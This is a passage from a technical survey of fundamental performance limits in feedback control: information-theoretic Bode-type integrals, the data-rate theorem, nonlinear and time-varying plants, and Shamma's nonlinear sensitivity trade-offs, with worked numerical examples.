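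The sensitivity-like function therefore describes one controller under one disturbance. Martins and colleagues point out that, for a given model of the disturbance, it is as informative about the error spectrum as the classical function. But an engineer who measures it under one disturbance cannot use it to predict the response to another, although |S| allows this in a linear loop.

### Sinusoids, coin tosses and errors without a spectrum

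The entropy floor is zero for any disturbance whose entropy rate is minus infinity, such as a pure sinusoid of known frequency ω but unknown amplitude and phase. Each value of the sinusoid equals 2 cos ω times the previous value, minus the value before that, so two measurements determine the rest. A floor of zero is correct because a controller can use this rule to cancel the sinusoid completely. For a sinusoid that repeats every four steps, the loop with S(z) = 1 + 1/z² cancels it from the third step on.

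Bode's integral still constrains this loop. Its gain |S| is zero at the sinusoid's frequency but 2 at the lowest and highest frequencies, and the average of log₂ |S| is zero. If a constant disturbance arrives later, the loop will double it. The entropy bound for the sinusoid does not reflect this amplification, because it concerns only the disturbance that is present.

For the coin-toss disturbance of ±1, the floor is also zero, although no controller can bring the error variance below 1. Fang and Zhu state that their bounds allow disturbances with any distribution. However, their definitions assume continuous-valued signals, and a discrete disturbance would make the bound trivial. Martins and colleagues observe that all real signals contain some noise with finite entropy. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the coin toss makes the entropy finite but raises the variance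 floor only to 0.0004.

If the error does not become stationary even in the long run, it has no power spectrum, so the sensitivity-like function is undefined. Martins and colleagues use entropy rates instead. *Sensitivity Analysis of Continuous-Time Linear Control Systems* similarly proposes mutual information rates as the measure in this case.

Martins and Dahleh (2005), in *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback*, use the covariance matrix of the errors, which exists even when the errors are not stationary. Its eigenvalues are the variances along a set of directions in which the errors are uncorrelated. If the disturbance is memoryless Gaussian noise of variance 1, the product of the eigenvalues is at least 1 for any causal controller and any number of steps, because a Gaussian has the largest entropy for a given covariance matrix.

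For example, if the loop e(k) = d(k) − 0.5 d(k−1) starts from rest, its first two errors have variances of 1 and 1.25 and a covariance of −0.5. The eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 0.61 and 1.64, and their product is 1. The two errors have the same sign in the eigenvector for the smaller eigenvalue and opposite signs in the other. This matches the loop's frequency response, which attenuates slow disturbances and amplifies fast ones.

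Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, measure performance by expected cost instead of entropy, and derive a lower bound on it for any causal controller that has only partial measurements. They apply the Gibbs variational principle, which relates an expected cost to an information penalty, to the joint probabilities of entire histories of states and measurements. A good controller keeps the state within a small region, which limits what the sensor can reveal and so tightens the bound. They solve for the point at which these two effects are consistent.

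On a one-dimensional linear problem with a known optimum, the bound is over 80 per cent of the optimal cost at moderate sensor noise. On tracking with a Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle with a limited turning circle, the bound remains informative at every noise level, while a version based on the uncontrolled motion gives no useful limit.

### A lower bound instead of an identity

When applied to the size of errors, the nonlinear result is a lower bound, one of the four kinds of limit. If the loop contains no hidden randomness, entropy is conserved, meaning h(e) = h(d) for every causal controller. But this does not fix the error's power, because the controller that swings between −100 and +100 also satisfies the equality, and switching it off removes nearly all of the error's power without increasing it at any frequency.

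*Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) recovers Bode's formula from an entropy-rate version by assuming a linear system and stationary Gaussian signals. Without the linearity assumption, a stationary Gaussian disturbance still produces a waterbed effect, but only relative to no control. If control reduces the error below its uncontrolled level at some frequencies, it must raise the error above that level at others.

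The linear identity also constrains how two controllers compare. If both stabilize the loop and the open loop has the same unstable poles in each case, their average log gains are equal, so neither can be better at every frequency. The inequality h(e) ≥ h(d) does not rule that out. Suppose the disturbance is memoryless and Gaussian with variance 1, and that one controller does nothing while the other injects independent Gaussian noise of variance 3. The second has an average log gain of one bit and four times the first's error power at every frequency.

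## The price of instability in nonlinear, time-varying and channel-limited loops

A controller can leave a stable plant alone but must act to stabilize an unstable one. In Bode's formula, this requirement adds the sum of log₂ |pᵢ| over the plant's unstable poles. In the loop with a pole at 2, the sum is one bit, and the errors determined the starting point to one more bit of precision at each step. More generally, when any causal controller stabilizes a linear plant, the errors must carry information about the initial state at a rate of at least this sum.

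### What the errors reveal about the initial state

Consider the plant x(k+1) = λx(k) + u(k) with |λ| > 1, where the controller computes u(k) from the errors up to step k. After n steps,

x(n) = λⁿ x(0) + (a sum that the errors determine).

Anyone who has seen the errors therefore knows x(0) except for the term x(n)/λⁿ, which shrinks as n grows. In terms of entropy, h(x(0) | Eₙ) = h(x(n) | Eₙ) − n log₂ |λ|. If the loop keeps the mean square of x(n) below some fixed V, then h(x(n) | Eₙ) is at most ½ log₂(2πeV), and

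I(Eₙ; x(0)) ≥ n log₂ |λ| + h(x(0)) − ½ log₂(2πeV).

The last two terms don't grow with n, so the errors supply at least log₂ |λ| bits per step about the initial state. A plant with several state variables has a matrix A in place of λ, and the rates for its unstable eigenvalues add up. Since h(Eₙ) = h(Dₙ) + I(Eₙ; w), and w includes the initial state,

h(e) − h(d) ≥ Σ log₂ |λᵢ|,

where the sum covers the eigenvalues with |λᵢ| > 1. The plant must be linear, its initial state must have finite entropy and its state must stay bounded in mean square, but the controller can be any causal one. Martins and colleagues proved this for plants with one input and one output, and Okano and colleagues extended it to plants with several.

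For an eigenvalue of 2, the extra bit per step quadruples the lower bound on the error variance. If the disturbance is memoryless Gaussian noise of variance 1, the bound is 4. The loop L(z) = 1.5/(z − 2) achieves this bound because its gain from disturbance to error is 2 at every frequency.

### The data-rate theorem

The sum also determines how much data a controller needs. Suppose a sensor measures the state of x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) and sends the controller one of M symbols, or log₂ M bits, at each step. The controller starts with only the information that x(0) lies in an interval of width 1.

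With two symbols, the sensor can indicate which half of the interval contains the state. This halves the width, the plant doubles it, and the control action recentres the interval. The state stays bounded, but the uncertainty about its position never shrinks. If a disturbance can also push the state anywhere within a range of width r at each step, the interval widens by r every time and the state can't be kept bounded. With three symbols, the width goes from W to 2W/3 + r and settles at 3r. With four symbols, it settles at 2r. If the sensor alternates between sending one bit and two, the width settles into alternating between 3r and 4r.

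No code can keep the state bounded with less than one bit per step. The same sequence of symbols always produces the same control actions, so two initial states that generate the same symbols are 2ⁿ times as far apart after n steps. To keep the state within a width W, each sequence can therefore cover at most W/2ⁿ of the initial interval, and the sensor needs at least 2ⁿ/W different sequences.

In general, stabilizing a linear plant takes an average of at least Σ log₂ |λᵢ| bits per step, summed over the plant's unstable eigenvalues λᵢ. Serdar Yüksel's *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* credits this result, the data-rate theorem, to Wong and Brockett, Baillieul, Tatikonda and Mitter, and Nair and Evans, who worked with different assumptions about noise and channels. For a noisy channel, the capacity (the highest rate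 at which it can carry information reliably) replaces the data rate. Yüksel states that a capacity below the sum rules out stable long-run statistics. A capacity above it is enough if the plant's system matrix A is diagonalizable, the noise is Gaussian and the channel has no memory.

However, enough capacity does not guarantee a small state. Suppose the sensor sends the exact state but the channel loses each message with probability p. This channel has infinite capacity, and every message that arrives lets the controller cancel all but the latest noise. After j losses in a row, which have a probability proportional to pʲ, the variance has grown by a factor of about 4ʲ. The average variance is therefore infinite if p is 1/4 or more, even though the state keeps returning to the noise level.

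When the noise is Gaussian and the channel has finitely many symbols, a working scheme also needs sensor and controller memory without a fixed limit. It can use that memory, for example, to widen the sensor's range after a large disturbance. If the memory has only finitely many values, the control action has a maximum size, and the noise will eventually push the state so far out that even the largest action can't bring it back. Yüksel proves this for scalar plants, including nonlinear ones whose slope stays above 1 for large states.

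### Noisy channels and performance

The data-rate theorem concerns stability only. Martins and Dahleh (2008) asked how much a controller can also suppress disturbances when its feedback passes through a channel of capacity C. Fang, Ishii and Chen (2014), in *Control over Additive White Gaussian Noise Channels*, restate their result as

(1/2π) ∫ min{0, log₂ √(Φₑ/Φ_d)} dω ≥ Σ log₂ |λᵢ| − C.

The left side includes only the frequencies at which the loop attenuates the disturbance. The theorem assumes a linear plant with a bounded mean-square state, a causal controller, an error that becomes stationary in the long run, and a stationary Gaussian disturbance in which each value is a linear combination of earlier ones plus new noise.

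Stabilization uses Σ log₂ |λᵢ| bits of the channel's capacity C, leaving only C − Σ log₂ |λᵢ| for attenuation. For a plant with an eigenvalue of 2 and a channel of 3 bits per step, the remainder is 2 bits. Tenfold attenuation takes 3.32 bits at each frequency, so the loop can achieve it over at most 60 per cent of the band. With a channel of 1.5 bits per step, the maximum is 15 per cent. Bode's integral sets no such ceiling, because a designer can always get more attenuation at some frequencies by accepting more amplification at others. With a finite channel, accepting more amplification can't raise total attenuation above the remaining capacity.

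The channel's own noise also enters the loop. Fang and colleagues show that additive white Gaussian noise in the channel raises the average log gain by at least −½ log₂(1 − 2^{−2C}), which is 0.21 bits for C = 1 and 0.05 bits for C = 2. This bound assumes the worst combination of encoder, decoder and disturbance, so the increase may be smaller with a well-designed encoder.

In many machines, the designer can't choose the encoder because the sensor is fixed hardware that saturates or distorts the signal. *Sensing-Limited Control of Noiseless Linear Systems Under Nonlinear Observations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a linear sensor and shows that stabilizing the plant requires the directed information rate from the state to the observations to exceed the plant's expansion rate. Directed information measures what each new observation reveals about the states so far,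 given the earlier observations, and leaves out dependence that arises only because the controller acts on the observations. For example, a sensor that reports the sign of the state and is wrong 10 per cent of the time supplies at most 0.53 bits per step, so it can't stabilize a plant whose state doubles at each step. The proof that a high enough rate is also sufficient assumes log-concave probability densities, which have a single peak and tails that fall off at least exponentially. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) develops the lower bound further for nonlinear, non-Gaussian observations. Both papers still assume a linear plant.

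*Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) removes the restriction to linear plants and also covers stable ones. Its lower bound depends on the plant's uncontrolled motion and on the steady-state distribution that the controller has to maintain. It can therefore be positive where the data-rate theorem requires no information at all. A linear example shows why. Let x(k+1) = ax(k) + u(k) + w(k), where w is Gaussian noise of variance 1. Holding the variance of the state at v takes at least

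½ log₂(a²v/(v − 1)) bits per step.

With a = 0.9, the plant has a variance of 5.3 without control, so keeping it at that level requires no bits, but reducing it to 2 takes 0.35 bits per step. With a = 2, a variance of 2 takes 1.5 bits per step, and the requirement falls towards one bit as the allowed variance v increases. The data-rate theorem gives only this one-bit limit of the trade-off between data rate and variance.

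### Linear plants that change over time

If the plant's matrix changes from step to step, its eigenvalues at each step no longer determine whether the plant is stable. Suppose a scalar plant multiplies its state alternately by 4 and by 1/2. The state doubles every two steps, so the required data rate is half a bit per step. Summing log₂ |λ| over only the unstable steps and dividing by the total number of steps gives one bit per step, which is too high. With two state variables, the same calculation can give too low a rate. Suppose that at even steps the plant replaces the first variable with twice the second and sets the second to zero, and at odd steps it does the same with the variables swapped. Both matrices have only zero eigenvalues, yet a state that starts in the second variable at an even step grows fourfold every two steps.

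The relevant quantity is the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average of the logarithm of growth along a given direction. For the plant with factors 4 and 1/2, it is 0.5 bits per step. This average may not converge. If a plant alternates between multiplying by 2 and multiplying by 4 over ever longer stretches, the average can keep moving between 1 and 2 bits per step. The dichotomy spectrum handles such cases by giving an interval of possible growth rates, here from 1 to 2 bits per step.

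Iglesias (2002) used this spectrum to derive a counterpart of Bode's integral for time-varying linear plants in continuous time. Wan, Li and Hovakimyan, in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Continuous-Time Control and Filtering Limitations*, the full version of a 2026 journal article, restate it with three conditions:

- Every motion of the plant splits into a part that shrinks and a part that grows, each at a uniform exponential rate.
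- The closed loop returns to rest at a uniform exponential rate.
- The input affects the output only through at least two successive integrations.

The theorem replaces the average over frequency with an average over time of a quantity derived from the sensitivity operator. This average equals the mean growth rate of the plant's unstable part. It lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends of the spectrum's unstable intervals. For a time-invariant plant, each interval shrinks to a point, and the average equals the classical sum over unstable poles.

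### Nonlinear plants

Nair, Evans and colleagues (2004), in *Topological Feedback Entropy and Nonlinear Stabilization*, approach nonlinear plants by asking how many different instructions a controller needs. They consider a noiseless plant, x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), and a bounded region K in which the controller must keep the state. They define topological feedback entropy as follows.

1. Cover K with overlapping open sets. An observer learns only which set contains the state.
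2. Assign to each set a fixed sequence of τ inputs that brings every state in the set back into the interior of K.
3. Repeat this for j rounds. The record of observed sets narrows down where the state began. Count the smallest number N of records whose starting regions still cover K.
4. Compute the rate log₂ N / (jτ) as j grows, and take the lowest value over all covers, input assignments and values of τ.

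No coding scheme can keep the state in K at a data rate below this entropy, and some schemes come arbitrarily close to it. The theorem requires f to be continuous in the state, the sensor to measure the whole state, the channel to be error-free, and K to be a region that some choice of inputs can make the plant return to. If f is continuously differentiable, the entropy near a fixed point (a state that a constant input leaves unchanged) is the sum of log₂ |λᵢ| over the unstable eigenvalues of the Jacobian there. Locally, the nonlinear plant therefore needs the same data rate as its linear approximation.

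Feedback entropy differs from ordinary topological entropy, which measures how fast an uncontrolled system produces information about its initial state. Nair and colleagues show this with the tent map, which stretches the unit interval to twice its length and folds it back. Its topological entropy is one bit per step, but its feedback entropy is zero because the folding keeps the state in bounds without control. Holding the state at the map's fixed point of 2/3, however, requires one bit per step by the local formula, because the slope there is −2. The information a controller needs thus depends on its task as well as on the plant. For this reason, *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026), which estimates expansion rates from products of Jacobians, warns against treating such a rate as the data-rate threshold of a nonlinear loop. *Topological entropy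 of nonlinear time-varying systems* (2025) studies systems whose nonlinear rule changes with time.

Local results are of limited use when noise can throw the state far from the fixed point. Yüksel therefore studies plants of the form x(k+1) = f(x(k), w(k)) + Bu(k), where w is independent noise that can be unbounded. For each value of the noise, f must be an invertible and continuously differentiable function of the state. The initial state must have finite entropy, and the state's entropy must not grow in proportion to time. The channel's output may depend on the plant only through the signals that the sensor has sent. Under these conditions, the directed information rate through the channel is at least

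the long-run average of E log₂ |det J(x, w)|,

where J is the Jacobian of f with respect to the state and E averages over the state and the noise.

The proof tracks the entropy of the state. At each step, f changes this entropy by the average of log₂ |det J|. The control action shifts the state by an amount the controller knows, so it doesn't change the entropy conditional on the channel's outputs. Only new information from the channel can offset the growth. If the channel only adds noise, the directed information rate equals the entropy rate of the received signal minus that of the noise, which gives the theorem the form of Bode's integral.

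The nonlinear bound is weaker than the linear one partly because it depends on where the controller keeps the state. The plant f(x) = 2x + sin x has a slope of 3 at zero and 1 at π. With little noise, holding the state near zero takes about 1.58 bits per step, while holding it near π takes almost none. If the state is spread evenly over a full period of the sine, the requirement is 0.90 bits per step. The only bound that applies to every controller is the minimum of log₂ |det J| over all states, where J is the plant's Jacobian, and for this plant that minimum is zero. In a linear plant, J is the same everywhere, so the controller can't reduce the required rate by moving the state to a different region.

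Contracting directions also cancel expanding ones in the determinant. A linear plant that doubles one state variable and halves another has a determinant of 1, so the bound is zero, although the data-rate theorem requires one bit. Yüksel therefore recovers Bode's formula only for linear plants whose eigenvalues are all unstable.

Yüksel also gives a lower limit on how often control fails when the capacity C is below m, the minimum of log₂ |det J|. If the noise is additive and M is the maximum of log₂ |det J|, the state lies outside any fixed bound with a long-run probability of at least (m − C)/M. For example, a plant whose state doubles at each step, controlled through a channel with a capacity of half a bit per step, is outside any such bound at least half the time.

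In a contractive plant, where nearby trajectories draw together, the effect of the initial state fades over time. Yu, Mehta and Meyn (2008), in *Belief Propagation in Feedback Systems*, measure this with Fisher information, which limits how precisely an unbiased estimator can recover an unknown quantity. Suppose an uncontrolled state shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step and the measurements contain noise of variance 1. Together, all the measurements carry Fisher information 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, so no unbiased estimate of the initial state can have a variance below 0.19. Yu and colleagues prove that the information also stays finite for nonlinear plants with negative Lyapunov exponents. In 2010, Yu and Mehta published a Bode-type limit for nonlinear plants, which Wan and colleagues list as a result about contractive systems.

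### Continuous time

Most of these proofs count entropy at each time step, so they don't carry over directly to continuous time. Sampling more finely doesn't help, because the entropy per second diverges as the sampling interval shrinks. For example, unit-strength white noise integrated over an interval of length δ is Gaussian with variance δ, so its entropy is about −127 bits per second at 100 samples per second and about −2,900 at 1,000. Kolmogorov's spectral formula for the entropy rate also fails, because it integrates over all frequencies, and for white noise that integral is infinite. Mutual information is a difference between two entropies whose divergent parts cancel, so its rate stays finite as the sampling becomes finer.

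Li and Hovakimyan (2013) used mutual information rates to show that

(1/2π) ∫ ln √(Φₑ/Φ_d) dω ≥ Σ pᵢ,

where the integral covers all frequencies and the sum covers the plant's unstable poles. A continuous-time pole p makes the state grow as e^{pt}, so a pole of 0.69 per second doubles it every second. As *Sensitivity Analysis of Continuous-Time Systems based on Power Spectral Density* notes, the bound allows nonlinear controllers, unlike the classical formula. The plant must still be linear and the disturbance stationary and Gaussian. *Sensitivity Analysis of Continuous-Time Linear Control Systems* derives similar bounds for the effects of measurement noise, with a weight of 1/ω² to keep the integrals finite. Li and Hovakimyan have also published a Bode-like integral for stochastic switched systems, which jump at random between several modes of operation.

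These proofs sample the signals and then let the interval shrink, which brings in technical conditions and an artificial delay. Wan and colleagues avoid both by using Duncan's theorem, which expresses mutual information in terms of estimation error. If the disturbance is white noise of unit strength, the information that the error signal carries about the initial state and any outside commands is

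½ E ∫ (u − û)² dt.

Here u is the control signal and û is the best estimate of it from the errors so far. The formula does not require stationary signals or a linear plant.

For a linear plant with one unstable pole a and linear feedback u = Kx, let P be the variance of the error in estimating the state. It obeys dP/dt = 2aP − K²P² and settles where K²P = 2a. The information rate is half of K²P, so it then equals a for every stabilizing gain K. If a varies over time, there is a waterbed effect in time instead of frequency. The logarithm of P rises whenever K²P is below 2a, so K²P must later exceed 2a to make up the shortfall and bring P back down.

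The formula also bounds the control effort. The information rate is at most half the mean square of u, and for a linear plant it is at least a, even if the controller is nonlinear. The mean square of u is therefore at least 2a, and the linear controller u = −2ax attains this bound.

For nonlinear plants, Wan and colleagues compute the rate with the Stratonovich–Kushner equation, which updates the best estimate of the plant's state from noisy measurements. They suggest using the rate to test whether a controller can stabilize the plant. But the rate depends on the controller as well as the plant, so an engineer can calculate it only after choosing a controller. For a linear plant, the sum of the unstable poles sets a minimum rate before the engineer chooses one.

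## Sensitivity limits for nonlinear plants that cannot be inverted

The entropy floor on the error is zero for a fully predictable disturbance. But a controller that knows a disturbance exactly may still be unable to cancel it, because no acceptable input makes the plant produce a matching signal. Limits of this kind concern the worst case over a set of disturbances and don't involve probabilities. They measure a signal by its energy, the sum of its squared values or, in continuous time, the integral of its square.

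### Sensitivity as an operator

With sensitivity again treated as an operator on whole signals, S turns the disturbance d into the error e, and the complementary sensitivity T turns d into the plant's response y. Since e = d − y,

Sd + Td = d

for every disturbance to which the loop responds with finite energy. In other words, S + T = I, where I is the operator that leaves a signal unchanged. As Seron and colleagues point out, this follows from the layout of the loop and from the fact that the disturbance adds to the output. The plant and the controller can be linear or nonlinear.

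T also describes the effect of measurement noise. With sensor noise n and no disturbance, the controller receives n − y, just as it receives d − y with a disturbance d and no noise, so the plant's response to the noise is Tn. If a loop reduces a disturbance to a tenth of its size, the same signal entering as noise reaches the output almost in full.

When both a disturbance d and measurement noise n are present, the error is S(d + n) − n. In a linear loop this equals Sd − Tn, so an engineer can study the two effects separately, but a nonlinear loop doesn't allow this separation.

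Chaillet and Ito, in *A sensitivity trade-off arising in small-gain design for nonlinear systems*, find a related trade-off for two nonlinear systems that feed into each other, each with its own disturbance. Suppose an engineer can make the first system as insensitive as desired to all its inputs. Its own disturbance then has almost no effect, but it also stops reacting to the second system, which behaves as if there were no feedback. Chaillet and Ito assume that at every state some disturbance of limited size pushes the second system further from rest. They prove that, for any chosen distance, a bounded disturbance can keep the combined state at least that far from rest in the long run, however the engineer tunes the first system.

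### Signals that the plant cannot produce

Consider the linear plant y(k) = u(k) − 2u(k−1), which is at rest before step 0, and a disturbance that consists of a single pulse, d = (1, 0, 0, …). To match the pulse exactly, the inputs would have to be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on without end. If the input has finite energy, the output always satisfies

y(0) + y(1)/2 + y(2)/4 + … = 0,

because each input enters the sum twice and the two contributions cancel. For the pulse, the same sum is 1, so the error has to make up the difference. The smallest total squared error that does so is 0.75. A controller can't do better even if it knows about the pulse from the start, as long as it can't act before step 0.

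This plant has a zero at z = 2, meaning its transfer function is zero there. In continuous time, the corresponding zeros lie in the right half of the complex plane. Plants with a real zero of this kind first respond in the wrong direction. An output that settles at a positive value must be negative at some earlier step for the weighted sum to be zero.

A nonlinear plant has a range, the set of all finite-energy outputs it can produce, even though it has no transfer function and so no zeros in this sense. Seron and colleagues call a nonlinear plant nonminimum phase if there are finite-energy signals that it can neither produce nor approximate. In the linear example, the pulse is such a signal. Putting a nonlinear actuator in front of that plant doesn't let it produce or approximate the pulse, because the outputs still satisfy the same equation.

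Delays and actuator limits, like zeros, can leave gaps in the range. A plant that reacts one step late can't produce a signal that begins at step 0. An actuator limited to ±1 can match a disturbance of size 0.5 but not one of size 2. By contrast, scaling a disturbance never changes whether a linear plant can match it.

### Shamma's theorem

Shamma (1991), in *Performance limitations in sensitivity reduction for nonlinear plants*, proved that a gap in the range can cause a waterbed effect. His theorem concerns the following objects:

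- a causal plant G, which may be nonlinear and time-varying;
- a set D of disturbances whose energies all lie below some fixed value;
- a set Ω of frequencies with nonzero total width;
- a sequence of causal controllers K₁, K₂, …, each of which stabilizes G and gives a sensitivity operator Sᵢ.

Suppose D contains a disturbance outside the weak closure of the plant's range. If the largest error energy within Ω, taken over all disturbances in D, tends to zero along the sequence of controllers, then the largest total error energy grows without bound.

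The weak closure consists of the range and all signals that the plant's outputs can approximate weakly. A sequence of signals converges weakly to a limit if the integral of its product with any fixed finite-energy signal converges to the same integral computed with the limit. The energy of the difference doesn't have to shrink, because it can move to ever higher frequencies or later times.

A relay shows why the theorem needs the weak closure of the plant's range. Suppose the plant can output only −1, 0 or 1, and the disturbance is 0.5 for one second. The error's magnitude is then at least 0.5 throughout that second, so its energy is at least 0.25, and the plant is nonminimum phase by Seron and colleagues' definition. But if the relay switches rapidly between 0 and 1 so that its output averages 0.5, the error alternates between 0.5 and −0.5. As the switching speeds up, the error energy in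 any fixed band of low frequencies tends to zero while the total stays at 0.25. There is no waterbed effect, and the theorem doesn't imply one, because the disturbance lies in the weak closure of the relay's range.

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Let d be a disturbance in D outside the weak closure, and let eᵢ = Sᵢd be the errors that it causes. Suppose their total energies stay below some fixed value.
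2. Every sequence of signals with bounded energy has a subsequence that converges weakly. Call its limit e*.
3. The energy of eᵢ within Ω tends to zero, so e* has no energy there. But e* is zero before the starting time, and a nonzero finite-energy signal with a definite start can't be missing a whole band of frequencies. Therefore e* = 0.
4. Each controller stabilizes the loop, so yᵢ = d − eᵢ is a finite-energy output of the plant. Since eᵢ converges weakly to zero along the subsequence, yᵢ converges weakly to d. That puts d in the weak closure of the range, which contradicts step 1.

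The argument uses only one disturbance, d, so the total error grows without bound under d. The theorem therefore applies even if D contains only one disturbance and the controller has perfect information about it.

Seron and colleagues prove a counterpart for T and unstable open loops, in which the restriction is on the open loop's inputs. For example, the open loop y(k+1) = 2y(k) + v(k), starting from rest, has a finite-energy output only if v(0) + v(1)/2 + v(2)/4 + … = 0. The outputs of the plant with a zero at 2 satisfied the same equation. Suppose that some possible noise signal lies outside the weak closure of all the inputs that give the open loops in the sequence finite-energy outputs. Then driving the worst response to noise in a band to zero makes the worst total response unbounded.

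### Bounds on the Lipschitz constant

By assuming more about the loop, Seron and Goodwin (1996), in *Sensitivity Limitations in Nonlinear Feedback-Control*, obtained bounds with definite values. Let ‖x‖ be the square root of the energy of a signal x. The Lipschitz constant of S is the smallest number c for which

‖Sd₁ − Sd₂‖ ≤ c ‖d₁ − d₂‖

holds for every pair of disturbances. In a linear, time-invariant loop, c is the peak of |S|. If S has a finite Lipschitz constant, then:

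- the constant of S is at least 1 when the open loop is nonminimum phase;
- the constant of T is at least 1 when the open loop is unstable.

To see why, suppose the constant c of S is below 1. For any target output y, we can start with any guess for the disturbance d and repeatedly replace it with y + Sd. Each round multiplies the distance between successive guesses by at most c, so they converge to a disturbance with d − Sd = y, which means Td = y. The open loop could then produce every finite-energy signal, which contradicts the gap in its range. The proof for T exchanges S and T. If the constant of T were below 1, every finite-energy signal would occur as an error entering the open loop, but an unstable open loop responds with finite energy to only some inputs.

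The bound on S is weak. With no control, S = I and the constant is exactly 1, so the bound alone doesn't imply that suppressing some disturbances amplifies others. Linear theory can give much larger lower bounds. Seron and colleagues consider an inverted pendulum on a carriage of equal mass, with a controller that measures only the carriage's position. The linear model has a zero at 1 and an unstable pole at √2, so the peaks of |S| and |T| are both at least 5.83, even if the designer doesn't require suppression in any band. For a nonlinear loop with both properties, the Lipschitz theorem gives a lower bound of only 1 for each operator.

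The Lipschitz assumption is also strong, as Seron and colleagues acknowledge. A single constant has to cover all pairs of disturbances, however large or close together. A relay can violate this because two nearly equal errors can trigger different actions. A controller that multiplies the last two errors can violate it because its response gets steeper as the errors grow. Seron and colleagues suggest the weaker assumption of a finite gain, which limits the energy of each error relative to that of its disturbance. But the proof above compares successive guesses, so a gain below 1 would not be enough for it.

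Later frequency-domain methods make similar assumptions. *Nonlinear Bandwidth and Bode Diagrams based on Scaled Relative Graphs* (2025) requires the linear parts of the loop to be stable and its nonlinear feedback part to be incrementally stable, a condition on differences between signals. Integrators, which add up their input over time, are common in motion control but violate the condition on the linear parts. The paper's method can still compute bounds at many frequencies if the inputs are restricted to periodic signals.

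Engineers can use the Lipschitz constants to check robustness. Suppose the real open loop equals the model minus an operator Δ. Seron and colleagues show that the loop remains stable if the Lipschitz constant of ΔS is below 1, which is guaranteed if the product of the constants of Δ and S is below 1. A nonminimum-phase loop can pass this product test only if the constant of Δ is below 1. The test is only sufficient, so a loop that fails it may still be stable.

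### Zero dynamics and cheap control

In *Feedback limitations in nonlinear systems*, Braslavsky, Mayne and colleagues (1999) used optimal control to find how small the output's energy can be when the input is barely penalized, a setting known as cheap control. The limit depends on the plant's zero dynamics, the internal motion that remains when the input holds the output at zero. If this motion is unstable, the controller must let the output move away from zero to stabilize it. The smallest attainable output energy equals the least energy needed to stabilize the zero dynamics, with the output acting as their input.

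For example, let z be an internal variable of a plant with

dz/dt = z + y and dy/dt = z + u.

If the controller holds y at zero, z grows as eᵗ. Bringing z back to zero from a starting value z₀ takes the least output energy, 2z₀², when y equals −2z. A powerful input can steer y to this value almost instantly, so the output energy can come as close to 2z₀² as desired. No controller can get below 2z₀², even one that measures both y and z.

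Adding a nonlinear term to the zero dynamics, so that dz/dt = z + z³ + y, raises the minimum to 2z₀² + z₀⁴. Doubling z₀ from 1 to 2 then multiplies the minimum by eight, from 3 to 24, whereas in the linear plant it multiplies the minimum by four. A linear approximation near zero would therefore underestimate the limit for large motions.

Aguiar, Hespanha and Kokotović, in *Performance Limitations in Reference-Tracking and Path-Following for Nonlinear Systems*, extend the result to an output that must track a reference signal. For a class of nonlinear systems, the smallest possible energy of the tracking error equals the least energy needed to stabilize the zero dynamics of the error system. If a linear plant has dz/dt = qz + y and the reference jumps from 0 to 1, this minimum is 2/q, so it is larger when the instability in the zero dynamics is slower. Middleton and Braslavsky (2001), in *Towards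 Quantitative Time Domain Design Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control*, use the same tools to study step responses and find that results from the linear case carry over for certain classes of nonminimum-phase systems.

This limit depends on the controller's task. Aguiar and colleagues' technical report, *Limits of Performance in Reference-Tracking and Path-Following for Nonlinear Systems*, shows that it disappears if the output only has to follow a geometric path, without a timetable. The controller can then use the speed along the path as an extra input to stabilize the zero dynamics.

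### Limits without an exchange rate

For a linear plant, one can calculate how much amplification a given amount of suppression requires. In the earlier example of a plant with a zero at z = 2 and a single pulse, the pulse has size 1 at every frequency. Because the weighted sum of the errors is 1, the average of log |E| over frequency, with weight 3/(5 − 4 cos ω), can't be negative, where |E| is the size of the error at each frequency. Seron and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for S, the Poisson integral. The lower half of the band carries about 80 per cent of the weight, so tenfold suppression there forces the error to reach at least 7,600 times the size of the disturbance at some higher frequency. Bode's integral alone gives a factor of 10. If the suppression covers only the lowest tenth of the band, the minimum amplification under the Poisson integral is about 2.5.

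This calculation uses only the equation that the plant's outputs satisfy, so it also holds for nonlinear controllers. But one linear equation generally can't describe the range of a nonlinear plant, and Shamma's theorem doesn't provide a weight to replace the one above. The theorem does imply that for any ceiling on the total error, the error in the band has a positive minimum. Because the proof is by contradiction, it doesn't give the value of this minimum or show how it depends on the ceiling. The minimum could be too small to matter in practice.

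*Amplitude-Dependent Bode Diagrams via Scaled Relative Graphs* (2026) gives a method for analysing a nonlinear loop's performance by both frequency and amplitude. The method helps an engineer evaluate a particular design, but it doesn't establish which trade-offs apply to every other controller.

Unlike Bode's integral, Shamma's limit also depends on the choice of D. For an actuator with limits of ±1 and no other dynamics, the theorem sets no limit if every disturbance stays between −1 and 1, but it applies if D includes a disturbance of 2 that lasts for a second. Even the linear plant with a zero at 2 can produce the disturbance (1, −2, 0, 0, …) exactly, with a single input of 1.

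## Whether nonlinear, time-varying or adaptive controllers can do better

When the plant is linear and time-invariant but the controller need not be, control theorists can often determine exactly whether a more complicated controller helps. The table lists the main results. "None" means that linear, time-invariant controllers do as well as any controller in the listed class, or come arbitrarily close.

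| Problem | Measure of size | Controllers allowed | Advantage over linear, time-invariant control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case disturbance, known plant | Energy | Linear time-varying | None |
| Worst-case disturbance, known plant | Energy | Nonlinear and time-varying | None |
| Worst-case disturbance, known plant | Largest value | Linear time-varying | None |
| Worst-case disturbance, known plant | Largest value | Nonlinear | Possible with several inputs and outputs |
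| Stability, unstructured model error | Energy | Nonlinear and time-varying, including adaptive | None |
| Stability, unknown plant gain | – | Linear periodic | Tolerates a wider range of gains |
| Stability, one of several known plants | – | Linear periodic | Always possible, even where time-invariant control fails |
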